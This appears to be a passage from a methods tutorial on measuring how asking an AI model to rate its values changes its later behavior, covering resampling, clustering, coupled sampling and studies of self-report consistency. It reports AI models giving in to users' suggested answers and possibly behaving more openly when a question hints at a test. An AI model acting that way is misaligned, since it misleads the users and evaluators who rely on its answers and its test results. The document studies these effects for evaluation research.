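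The contrast was larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, where Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model. The standard error from resampling was about six times that from the questions. Averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about 24% of its original size.

The approach comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which advised resampling each question until the resampling noise is small compared with the variation between questions. In Miller's worked example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang added measurements of both sources of variance in real evaluations, which Miller had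 not made.

Miller and Wang compare different models on the same question, so their approach has to be adapted to order effects, where the shop researcher compares one model with itself after two different histories. The algebra still works if the elicitation-first arm replaces one model and the isolated arm replaces the other. Wang's finding about which noise is larger might not hold, because all the data behind it come from tests with correct answers. If a rating question strongly affects what the assistant says about kettles but not about toasters, the choice of scenarios could matter more than the resampling.

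### How many runs does one scenario need?

In the kettle example, the assistant disclosed the fault in 62% of runs in the isolated arm and 78% in the elicitation-first arm. With only one scenario, all the noise comes from resampling. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.236 for the first arm and 0.172 for the second. The runs are independent, so the variances sum to 0.407. With n runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two disclosure rates is √(0.407/n).

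| Runs per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for the 16-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 points | −24 to 56 |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 3.5 to 28.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 12 to 20 |

With 10 runs per arm, the effect is smaller than its standard error. With 100, the interval excludes zero, so she has fairly good evidence that the rating question raised the disclosure rate, but she still can't tell whether the increase was small or large.

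She can treat the ratings the same way. If they have a standard deviation of about 1 point in both arms, 100 runs per arm give a standard error of 0.14 for the difference between arms. The interval for the backward carryover of −0.5 is then about −0.78 to −0.22.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it usually makes the uncertainty look much too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the kettle example, an assistant that discloses the fault 78% of the time will disclose it in all 10 runs about 8% of the time, and the formula then gives that arm a standard error of zero. An exact test is safer for small samples. If the assistant disclosed the fault in 6 of 10 runs in one arm and 8 of 10 in the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.63, so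 the result would be no evidence of an order effect.

It's best to choose the number of runs before starting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 16-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 125 runs per arm. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,400 per arm, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

### How many scenarios?

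She would learn a lot about the kettle scenario from the 1,000 runs in the last row of the table. To know how asking for a rating affects the assistant's disclosures in general, she also has to account for how the effect might vary between scenarios.

Suppose the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the resampling variance is about 0.407 in all of them. (This slightly overstates the noise, since replies vary less in scenarios where the rate is close to 0% or 100%.) With J scenarios and K resamples per arm in each, the standard error of the average effect is

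SE = √(0.20²/J + 0.407/(J × K)).

The following designs all use 1,000 runs per arm:

| Scenarios | Resamples per arm in each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 points |
| 40 | 25 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5 points |

With one scenario, more resampling can't bring the standard error below 20 points, because she has still sampled only one of the products she could have tested. She also couldn't detect this error from her data, because she can't measure how much the effect varies between scenarios with only one.

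For a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios is therefore better than adding resamples. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Spending the budget to ask each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that prioritized new questions. This is compatible with Wang's advice to average many answers, since averaging helps most when the set of questions is fixed or new ones are expensive.

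The shop researcher has to write each scenario and check its product record, so she may prefer fewer scenarios with more resamples. By Miller's sample-size formula, she needs 45 scenarios with 25 resamples per arm, or 351 scenarios with one resample per arm, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points. The plan with fewer scenarios takes more runs in total, 2,250 rather than 702.

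### Why resamples need clustering

With 40 scenarios and 25 resamples, treating the 1,000 replies in each arm as if they came from 1,000 different scenarios would understate the uncertainty. Replies from the same scenario share its product, its fault and whatever effect the rating has there, so a 25th reply about the kettle provides little information about toasters. Pooling them would give a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 3.8, and an interval of 12 to 20 instead of about 8.6 to 23.4.

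Clustering corrects this by treating all the replies from one scenario as a group. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the researcher can do it in two steps:

1. In each scenario, subtract the disclosure rate in the isolated arm from the rate in the elicitation-first arm.
2. Treat the 40 differences as 40 observations, and divide their standard deviation by √40.

In the example, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 23.7 points, which gives the correct standard error of 3.8.

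The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Anthropic's summary of the paper warns that ignoring clusters can lead researchers to report a difference between models where none exists. It advises clustering on the unit researchers sample, which for DROP is the passage. If the 40 shop scenarios were really ten products with four wordings each, the researcher would have to cluster by product.

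Clusters can also form within one scenario. If she sampled 10 replies after each rating, those 10 would tend to be alike, as Smolin and Wilder's answers were after the same reasoning text. Resampling the whole branch each time avoids this.

The spread of the 40 differences also shows whether the order effect varies between scenarios, but only after she subtracts the resampling noise. Even if the rating raised disclosure by exactly 16 points in every scenario, 25 resamples per arm would make the measured differences vary with a standard deviation of √(0.407/25), or 12.8 points. Wang's correction subtracts the resampling variance divided by K (here 25) from the observed variance. This gives 0.0563 − 0.0163 = 0.04, which matches the true standard deviation of 20 points. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of the variance between questions were typically off by about 70% on a set of 500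 math problems with five answers each, even with 2,000 questions redrawn from the set.

### Using the same random numbers in both branches

Coupled sampling generates outputs in two branches with the same random numbers, which can reduce the noise without extra runs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues developed it for comparing models. They used a Gumbel-max sampler, which draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The sampler adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the probability the model gave it. To couple two branches, the program gives each token the same random number in both.

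Suppose the assistant has to answer "yes" or "no" when a customer asks whether the kettle has a known fault. The probability of "yes" is 0.62 in the isolated arm and 0.78 in the elicitation-first arm. If the sampler draws 0.2 for "yes" and 1.1 for "no", the totals are:

| Arm | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | ln 0.62 + 0.2 = −0.28 | ln 0.38 + 1.1 = 0.13 | no |
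| Elicitation-first | ln 0.78 + 0.2 = −0.05 | ln 0.22 + 1.1 = −0.41 | yes |

The draw favored "no", but after the rating question "yes" was probable enough to be sampled anyway. Over many draws, both branches answer "yes" 62% of the time and both answer "no" 22% of the time. In the other 16%, only the elicitation-first branch answers "yes". The average difference is still 16 points, but the variance of each pair's difference is 0.16 − 0.16² = 0.134, compared with 0.407 for independent draws. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls from 6.4 to 3.7 points.

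Benz and colleagues proved a general identity for this reduction:

Var(independent difference) = Var(coupled difference) + 2 × Cov(coupled scores).

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together under the same random numbers. In the example, twice the covariance is 0.273, which accounts for the fall from 0.407 to 0.134. Coupling doesn't help if the covariance is zero, and it makes the estimate noisier if the covariance is negative.

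In the experiments, coupling two small Llama models of different sizes gave the same precision on computer science questions with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed version of it, and was essentially zero for very different models. One model with two histories may behave like a pair of similar models if the earlier turn changes its probabilities only slightly, but the experiments did not test this.

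An earlier experiment comes closer to comparing histories. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) changed the text in the context but kept the model and random numbers the same. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, then generated the rest again after her name was changed to Maeve in the first sentence. The story diverged after a few words with new random numbers, but stayed the same for a while with the original ones, until Maeve wished for her lost love to return, which Lyra never did. In a larger test with 4,000 edited answers, reusing the random numbers also kept the new text closer to the original on average.

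### When coupling helps less

Long replies limit the benefit of coupling, because one different token changes the context for every token after it. If two branches that have agreed so far have a 99% chance of agreeing on the next token, only about 37% of pairs will still be identical after 100 tokens. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026), which uses coupling to compare sampling rules, proves that the variance per pair is at most the probability that the two texts diverge, since identical texts contribute a difference of zero. When nearly every pair diverges, this bound is close to 1, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement over independent draws. Coupling might still help if both versions of a reply tend to mention the fault, but the researcher would have to measure the covariance to know.

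Coupling works best for one-token answers, but she may not need to sample those. If the interface reports token probabilities, she can read 0.62 and 0.78 and subtract, as Benz and colleagues point out for two-option questions. Miller also recommends using probabilities whenever a model answers in a single token without reasoning first. But in the elicitation-first arm, she would still have to average over the ratings the model might have given.

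Setting the same random seed in both branches may not couple them. In the elicitation-first arm, the model generates a rating before the reply, which uses up some of the random numbers, so the first word of the reply gets a different number than in the isolated arm. Chatzi and colleagues note the same problem when two inputs differ in length. Similarly, in epidemic simulations, an extra infection in one scenario can change which random numbers all later events receive, according to *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026).

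Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends computing each random number from a label for the run and step, not from how many numbers have already been used. The shop researcher could label the numbers by position in the reply, so that the first word gets the same numbers in both arms whatever came before it.

The way the sampler uses its random numbers also matters. A common sampler lines up the tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token where a random number lands. If an early token becomes more probable, the later stretches shift, and the same number can land on a different token. In Mahale's simulations with 32 tokens, two moderately different distributions gave the same token in 41% of draws with this sampler and in 82% with the best possible coupling. Mahale used made-up distributions and did not run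 a language model, so the figures only illustrate the problem.

Many hosted interfaces don't let callers set a random seed, and fewer let them replace the sampler. A researcher without that access has to sample each branch independently, unless the provider runs the experiment for her. Even with full control, differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can make two branches produce different tokens when the choice of token is close.

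Coupling also does not reduce variation between scenarios. In the design with 40 scenarios and 25 resamples, it would lower the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.4 points, and only if the replies were single tokens.

Coupling can be used to estimate a difference between averages, but not to count how often individual pairs differ. In the coupled kettle example, asking for a rating never changed a "yes" to a "no". With independent draws, only the isolated branch would answer "yes" in about 14% of pairs, and only the elicitation-first branch would in about 30%. The difference in the overall "yes" rate is 16 points with either method. The absence of changes from "yes" to "no" under coupling results from how the sampler shares random numbers, so it doesn't show that asking for a rating never suppresses a disclosure.

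### Does temperature zero remove the noise?

The researcher could avoid these calculations by setting the temperature to zero, but this can hide or exaggerate an order effect. If the assistant answered with a single word, it would say "yes" in both arms, because 62% and 78% are both above half. She would measure no carryover, even though the rating question had changed the probability of "yes" by 16 points. If the probability had instead moved from 48% to 52%, she would measure a carryover of 100 points.

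Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can increase the variation between questions. If the probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. Wang found that on a set of coding questions, most of the noise came from resampling at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same.

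Temperature zero also leaves the model sensitive to wording. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, a small change to the rating question could reverse the answer, and rerunning the original wording would never reveal this. A study that uses only one wording would also miss this sensitivity at ordinary temperatures, however often it resamples.

Messing calculated 95% intervals for comparisons of chatbot answers, using one AI judge and one wording at a time. Such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Intervals from smaller samples contained it more often, because more data narrowed the interval but kept it centered on the result for that particular judge and wording.

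Wording doesn't always matter this much. Across four versions of the MMLU instructions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. In a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for about 44% of the variance in the average score, and wording accounted for less than 0.5%. These figures are for single scores, and a judge who is equally harsh in both arms would not change the difference between the arms. The shop researcher could run a small pilot with several wordings of the rating question and two or three judges to see whether the carryover changes.

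### Showing that there is no order effect

Sometimes a researcher hopes to find no order effect, for example because she wants to take both measurements in one conversation from then on. A nonsignificant difference is not enough to justify this, because "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable" (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026).

Instead, she can run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the effect is above the lower end of the margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper end. She can claim equivalence only if both are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies inside the margin, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains.

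Suppose she chooses a margin of 5 points and finds disclosure rates of 62% and 63% with 100 runs per arm. The difference is 1 point, but its 90% interval runs from about −10 to 12 points, so she can't rule out an effect twice as large as her margin. If there were no effect, she would need about 1,600 runs per arm for an 80% chance of passing the test.

The margin should depend on how the result will be used. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models in one group were equivalent, because that group differed from another by 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which was less than the usual disagreement between human raters. For the shop, she might ask how much the disclosure rate would have to change to alter the decision to use the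 assistant.

An effect can be real and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models a set of puzzles in English and Korean and tested whether their scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Twelve models passed, but a standard test also detected differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them.

If the researcher tests many scenarios, she should apply the equivalence test to the 40 clustered differences, not to the pooled replies. She should also report how much the effect varies between scenarios, because the average could be close to zero even if the rating question makes the assistant more open about kettles and less open about toasters.

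## What do same-context pairs show that fresh-context pairs do not?

The comparisons so far have used averages, such as the assistant's disclosure rate with and without a rating question beforehand. The shop researcher may also want to know whether higher ratings go with more disclosure, which requires pairing each rating with a result from the behavioral test. The two can come from one continuous context (a same-context pair) or from separate branches that share a prefix or settings (a fresh-context pair). The same model can show a strong correlation with one kind of pair and none with the other.

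### Where a correlation can come from

A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two quantities. If the researcher collects ratings E and behavior B from many prefixes h, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(E, B) = Cov_h(mean(E | h), mean(B | h)) + mean_h(Cov(E, B | h)).

The first part comes from differences between prefixes. Suppose some shops tell their assistants to be careful with customers, and others tell them to sell hard. Assistants in the careful shops may both rate openness higher and disclose more faults, so the two measurements correlate across shops. The second part comes from differences between runs that share a prefix. It is positive if, among runs that start from one shop's instructions, those with higher ratings also have more disclosures.

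For fresh-context pairs, the second part is zero unless the two branches share random numbers, as in coupled sampling. The rating and the reply are separate draws from the same prefix, and neither branch contains the other's output, so a 7 in one branch carries no information about the reply in the other. Any rating could be paired with any reply from the same prefix. Without coupling, fresh-context pairs can therefore correlate only across prefixes, personas, settings or models.

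Same-context pairs can also correlate within a prefix, because the rating is in the context when the model replies. In the elicitation-first arm of the earlier example, the assistant disclosed the fault 87% of the time after a rating of 7 and 67% of the time after a rating of 5, which gives a correlation of 0.24. Fresh-context pairs from the same prefix would have a correlation of zero, apart from sampling noise.

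But a correlation can detect carryover only if the carryover depends on the answer. The 0.24 reflects only the 20-point gap in disclosure between the two ratings. If the assistant had disclosed the fault 78% of the time after either rating, the correlation would have been zero, even though asking for the rating would still have raised disclosure from 62% to 78%.

It also needs the answers to vary, and they may vary very little. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about eating disorders. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 independent runs gave exactly the same score. This saturation, where the model gives one answer with near certainty, leaves no variation within the prefix to correlate. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that only about 7% of the variance in personas' self-reports came from differences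 between conversations under identical conditions. That share is low partly because the personas were designed to range from low to high intensity, but it still suggests that much of the correlation in persona studies has to come from differences between prefixes.

### Why subtracting the correlations doesn't isolate carryover

It's tempting to treat the fresh-context correlation as the model's real consistency and anything the same-context correlation adds to it as carryover. This is only roughly right. Let c(h) be the average carryover from the rating to the behavior in prefix h. If the rating comes first in the same-context pairs, then

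Cov(same) − Cov(fresh) = Cov_h(mean(E | h), c(h)) + mean_h(Cov(E, B | h)),

where the last term refers to the same-context pairs. Both terms on the right depend on whether the carryover is larger where the ratings are higher. Neither measures how large it is. If the rating question raised disclosure by 16 points in every shop and after every rating, the difference would be zero.

The two terms can also cancel. Suppose half of the shops are careful and half are pushy, with these averages:

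| Shops | Rating | Disclosure in the isolated arm | Disclosure after the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6.5 | 80% | 85% |
| Pushy | 5.5 | 40% | 75% |

The rating question has a much larger effect in the pushy shops, which brings the two kinds of shop closer together and reduces the covariance between prefixes from 0.10 to 0.025. If the same-context pairs also have a covariance of 0.075 within each shop, their total covariance is 0.10, the same as for the fresh-context pairs.

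The correlations still differ a little, because a yes-or-no outcome varies less at an overall rate of 80% than at 60%. If ratings within a shop have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.18 for fresh-context pairs and 0.22 for same-context pairs. The rating question raised disclosure by 20 percentage points on average, but a researcher who subtracted one correlation from the other would get 0.04 and might conclude there was hardly any carryover.

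### One session or two?

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of pair comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who gave their 11 models four tasks:

- Risk-taking: the model played 20 rounds of a card game, choosing how many cards to turn over when some of them carried a penalty.
- Sycophancy: it answered 52 moral dilemmas, then answered each again after the user had suggested the opposite answer.
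- Honesty: it answered 30 knowledge questions and gave its confidence in each answer twice.
- Implicit bias: it sorted words into social groups, such as assigning "peace" and "violence" to "Black" or "White".

Their main questionnaire was about a specific policy for the task. In the sycophancy task, for example, the model rated how much it agreed that it intended to follow independent judgment consistently when answering the dilemmas. Each task had two such policies, and the other one for sycophancy was to defer to the user when uncertain. The researchers combined three temperatures, three random seeds and three short system prompts into 27 settings and used both policies with each, which gave about 54 matched conditions per model. They calculated correlations within each model and averaged them across models.

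| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The first two columns of numbers give the correlation between self-report and behavior. The last two show how well each measurement in the same-session runs matched its counterpart in the separate-session runs. The drops for sycophancy and honesty were statistically significant, but the changes for the other two tasks were not.

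For sycophancy, the models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two designs, but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other, so Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the collapse to the behavior. The averages support this. The models gave in to the user in about 55% of cases in separate sessions, almost never after a questionnaire about independent judgment, and in 43% of cases after one about deferring.

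The models differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. Averaged over the tasks, Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 in one session to −0.14 in separate sessions. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from +0.38 to +0.66, so sharing a session can also weaken a correlation. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions.

The separate sessions may have had too little in common to produce a correlation. A seed changes only the random draw, and the system prompts were bland, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 30 personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas made self-reports more consistent between sessions, but the separate-session correlation rose only to +0.09 for sycophancy and fell to +0.38 for honesty. No model gained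 a positive correlation that it had lacked before. This answers much of the concern, though such persona details may have little to do with how readily someone gives in over a moral dilemma.

### What did separating the sessions remove?

The conclusion about sycophancy comes from an experiment in which the questionnaire always came first. Only the behavior had a different context in the two designs, so any systematic change had to appear there. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that has just given in to a user 20 times would report less commitment to independent judgment.

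Running the behavioral task in a separate session also removed both the model's answers and the policy wording it had rated. Kocielnik and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might treat a statement about following independent judgment as a weak instruction, whatever rating it gives. The collapse therefore shows that something in the questionnaire turn affected the behavior, but separating the effect of the question's wording from that of the model's own answers would require further experimental arms.

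The scoring also complicates the correlations, because the researchers scored behavior by how well it fit the policy in the matching questionnaire. In the same-session data for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, each model's results formed two clusters, one for each policy. The difference between the clusters can then produce almost all of the correlation, even if ratings and behavior are unrelated within each cluster. Only the card game showed a steady trend within each policy.

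For sycophancy, the researchers also correlated the difference between a model's ratings of the two policies with the difference in its behavior, and got −0.02. So the +0.47 is little evidence that models that commit more strongly to independent judgment give in less often. On the same check, the risk-taking correlation rose from +0.22 to +0.46. The check doesn't work for honesty because its two policies are not opposites, so the researchers call the honesty result provisional.

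The models also took the Big Five inventory, a general personality questionnaire with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". It mentions no policy and none of the tasks, and its scores had almost no correlation with behavior in either design. Yet when it came first in the same session, the models gave in to the user in 17% of cases instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9. Implicit bias hardly changed. The correlations alone would not have shown that taking the questionnaire first affected behavior.

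### Questionnaires in one long session

The same choice arises within a questionnaire, where each question can be asked in its own context or after all the earlier ones. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a 120-item personality test on seven models that are now old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. It did not test behavior.

They ran the test three times while varying one feature, such as the temperature, the wording of the answer options or their order, and counted how many questions received the same score all three times. Agreement was higher in one continuous session than in isolation in 26 of 35 comparisons (five features for each of seven models). When the order of the options changed, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score on 45% of questions in isolation and 91% in one session. When the instructions changed, its agreement was 53% in isolation and 33%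 in one session.

Sandhan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the earlier answers in the session, which act as examples for the later ones, rather than to a stable personality brought out by the long session. They tested this by replacing every earlier answer with the neutral option, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. The two GPT models then chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

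The order of the questions mattered for the same two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers arranged the items at random, grouped them by trait, or rotated through the traits. These two models' profiles shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait, while the GPT models' profiles stayed about the same. If a model copies its earlier answers, grouping similar questions will make its traits look more coherent than they are. These results may not hold for current models, but anyone who wants to use a single long session could easily repeat the test with the falsified answers.

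### Is a fresh-context correlation self-knowledge?

Stated preferences sometimes predict behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) found that five frontier models gave donation advice in line with their stated preferences without being told to act on them. The models also refused more often to recommend donations to the entities they liked less. Their performance on other tasks was not consistently linked to their preferences.

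Even when carryover can't explain such a correlation, the model may have no knowledge specific to itself. Its self-description could be accurate because it describes how AI assistants generally behave and the model is a fairly typical one.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behavior, including lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. They used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Each evaluation had several conditions. For sycophancy, these were academic subjects, and they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated them with the measured rates across conditions.

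Given only a description of the situation, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of +0.04 with their behavior. With the exact test questions in view, the results were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |

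So other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own description did. Part of that advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out some of the individual models' errors. Another comparison avoids this problem by using one model's predictions at a time. Those predictions had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, a difference of only 0.02.

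The result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model to know. They nearly did on the test of factual knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. But the share was far higher in some other evaluations, reaching about 97% in tests of a customer-service agent. The study asked for predicted rates, which are not quite the same as ratings of values. When Blandfort and Pawar instead framed the situations as conflicts between a model's values, the correlation was +0.09.

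The shop researcher could add the same controls. If the assistant's ratings predict disclosure across many shops' instructions, she can have a second model give ratings from the same prefixes, or ask the assistant how much a typical AI assistant would care about openness. If those ratings predict the assistant's disclosures equally well, the correlation shows that the instructions predictably affect both its ratings and its disclosures. She could still use the correlation to identify shops where customers are less likely to hear about faults, but it would not show that the assistant can report on itself.

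### Choosing a pairing

To test whether a rating predicts what the assistant does with ordinary customers, the researcher should use fresh-context pairs, because those customers won't have asked it to rate its values first. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise recommend separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict behavior in use. She needs many prefixes that differ in the ways real shops do, and several draws of each measurement per prefix. In the example of the careful and pushy shops, single draws gave a fresh-context correlation of 0.18. Averaging 25 ratings and 25 replies per shop would raise it to about 0.85, because most of the resampling noise would cancel. Two studies that average different numbers of runs can therefore report very different correlations for the same model.

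Same-context pairs can test whether the assistant acts on what it has just said. A customer might ask whether it always mentions defects, hear that it does, and then ask about the kettle. An agent might write a plan and then carry it out. The earlier statement is part of the situation being tested, so it should stay in the context. To measure how much the statement changed the behavior, the researcher should compare the average behavior in these pairs with the average in the isolated arm, because the correlation can miss the change.

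With a single prefix, fresh-context pairs can't produce a meaningful correlation, but a researcher can still detect a contradiction by comparing the two rates. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" in 90% of runs when asked whether it would tell a customer about a known fault, and discloses the fault in 62% of runs. At least 28% of the pairs will disagree, however she matches the answers with the replies. Random matching gives about 40%, and the extra 12 points come from the matching itself, so she shouldn't report 40% as the share of conversations in which the assistant contradicts itself. Only same-context pairs can measure that share, and only for conversations where the question has already been asked.

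Whichever pairing she uses, she should report the levels as well as the correlation. An assistant that overstated its disclosure rate by 30 points in every shop would have a perfect correlation between its stated and actual rates. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire scores and behavior differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for impulsive reactions to negative emotions, where the models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete scenarios. The bias ran the other way in Blandfort and Pawar's study, where models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

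## What in the earlier turn causes the carryover?

In the shop example, asking for a rating raised the disclosure rate from 62% to 78%. The rating turn adds several things to the context at once, and any of them could account for the 16-point increase. The question mentions known defects, so the topic is already in the context when the customer writes. The model may also behave consistently with the rating it gave, say a 7. A question about values may suggest that someone is testing the assistant. In the behavior-first arm, the model may also pick a rating that justifies how it has just treated the customer.

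The shop would respond differently to each of these. If mentioning defects is enough, customers who ask about defects already get the more open assistant. If the commitment matters, the shop could have the assistant state a disclosure policy at the start of every conversation. If the model reacts to signs of a test, the 78% applies to an assistant being tested, and ordinary customers should not expect the same treatment.

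### An arm for each cause

To tell the causes apart, the researcher can add arms that keep one part of the rating turn and remove or change another. Suppose she adds four and gets these results:

| What comes before the customer's question | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the isolated arm) | 62% |
| Filler: an unrelated questionnaire of the same length | 64% |
| Masked: the rating question, with "xx" in place of the answer | 71% |
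| Reattributed: the rating question and the same ratings, said to come from another assistant | 73% |
| Replaced: the rating question, with a 2 written in as the model's answer | 50% |
| The rating question and the model's own rating (the elicitation-first arm) | 78% |

Answering any questionnaire raises disclosure by 2 points. The wording of the rating question adds another 7, measured as the difference between the masked and filler arms. The model's answer adds the remaining 7. Of those, 5 depend on the answer being the model's own, because the same ratings have less effect when they come from another assistant. In the replaced arm, a rating of 2 pushes disclosure below the isolated rate, so the content of the answer matters too.

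The filler arm is needed because even an unrelated questionnaire can affect later answers. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, even the general personality questionnaire made models much less likely to give in to the user. The filler should use the same scale as the rating question and also ask for a one-digit answer, so that the two differ only in topic.

In the masked arm, the question still contains both the topic and any hint of a test, so the 7 points it adds could come from either. The model may also react to "xx" itself, since it is a strange thing to find in a conversation. A second mask, such as "[answer removed]", would give some idea of how much that matters.

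These comparisons also need more data than the original one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the step from 71% to 78%, you need about 600 runs per arm, nearly five times as many as for the full 16-point difference.

### Hiding the model's answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how models change their answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes was a certain city's, and recorded its answer and the probability it gave to each option. They then repeated the question in a second prompt that either showed the model's first answer or, in the masked arm, replaced it with "xx".

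The second prompt also included advice attributed to another model, which either agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was itself replaced with "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. There was no real adviser, so the researchers could choose both the advice and the accuracy. This gave 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. At the end of the prompt, the researchers told Gemma that it could change its original answer and asked for a final choice.

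Gemma changed its mind in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Those averages combine very different situations:

| Advice | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | near 0% |

(The 12% is inferred from the other figures.) Most of the overall gap therefore comes from trials with opposing advice, which Gemma usually followed when its own answer was hidden and usually rejected when that answer was visible.

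The condition with a hidden answer and no advice is the baseline. Its second prompt adds no information about the city and leaves out the model's earlier answer, so any change in the answer must come from sampling noise or small differences between the two prompts. Without this baseline, someone might mistake a 12% rate of changed answers for indecision caused by the experiment. Showing the earlier answer reduced the rate from its baseline level to zero.

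Showing Gemma its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer provided no new evidence about the city's latitude. In the baseline, its average confidence barely changed between the first and second prompts, which suggests that the mask itself had little effect.

The mask looks less harmless for GPT-4o. On a harder version of the task without advice, the model changed its answer in 35.2% of trials with the answer hidden and 0.7% with it shown. Its confidence in the baseline also fell by about 0.15. The message that its answer had been replaced, followed by an offer to change it, may have lowered the model's confidence in an answer it would otherwise have repeated. An extra arm that asked the question again in a fresh context would show how much of the 35.2% comes from the mask.

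Two other models also tended to stick with a visible answer, though all four models are now old. The average gap between hidden and shown trials was 16.7 points for the larger Gemma 3 27B. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before responding, changed its answer in 42.6% of hidden trials and 18.1% of shown ones.

### Replacing the answer

A model with its first answer in context might copy that answer without processing the question again. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that Gemma 3 12B always gets right, identifying which of two two-digit numbers is even. They either left the model's correct answer in place or replaced it with the wrong one. Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model abandoned the displayed answer in 8.8% of trials when it was correct and 74.5% when it was wrong, whereas a model that only copied would have kept both equally often.

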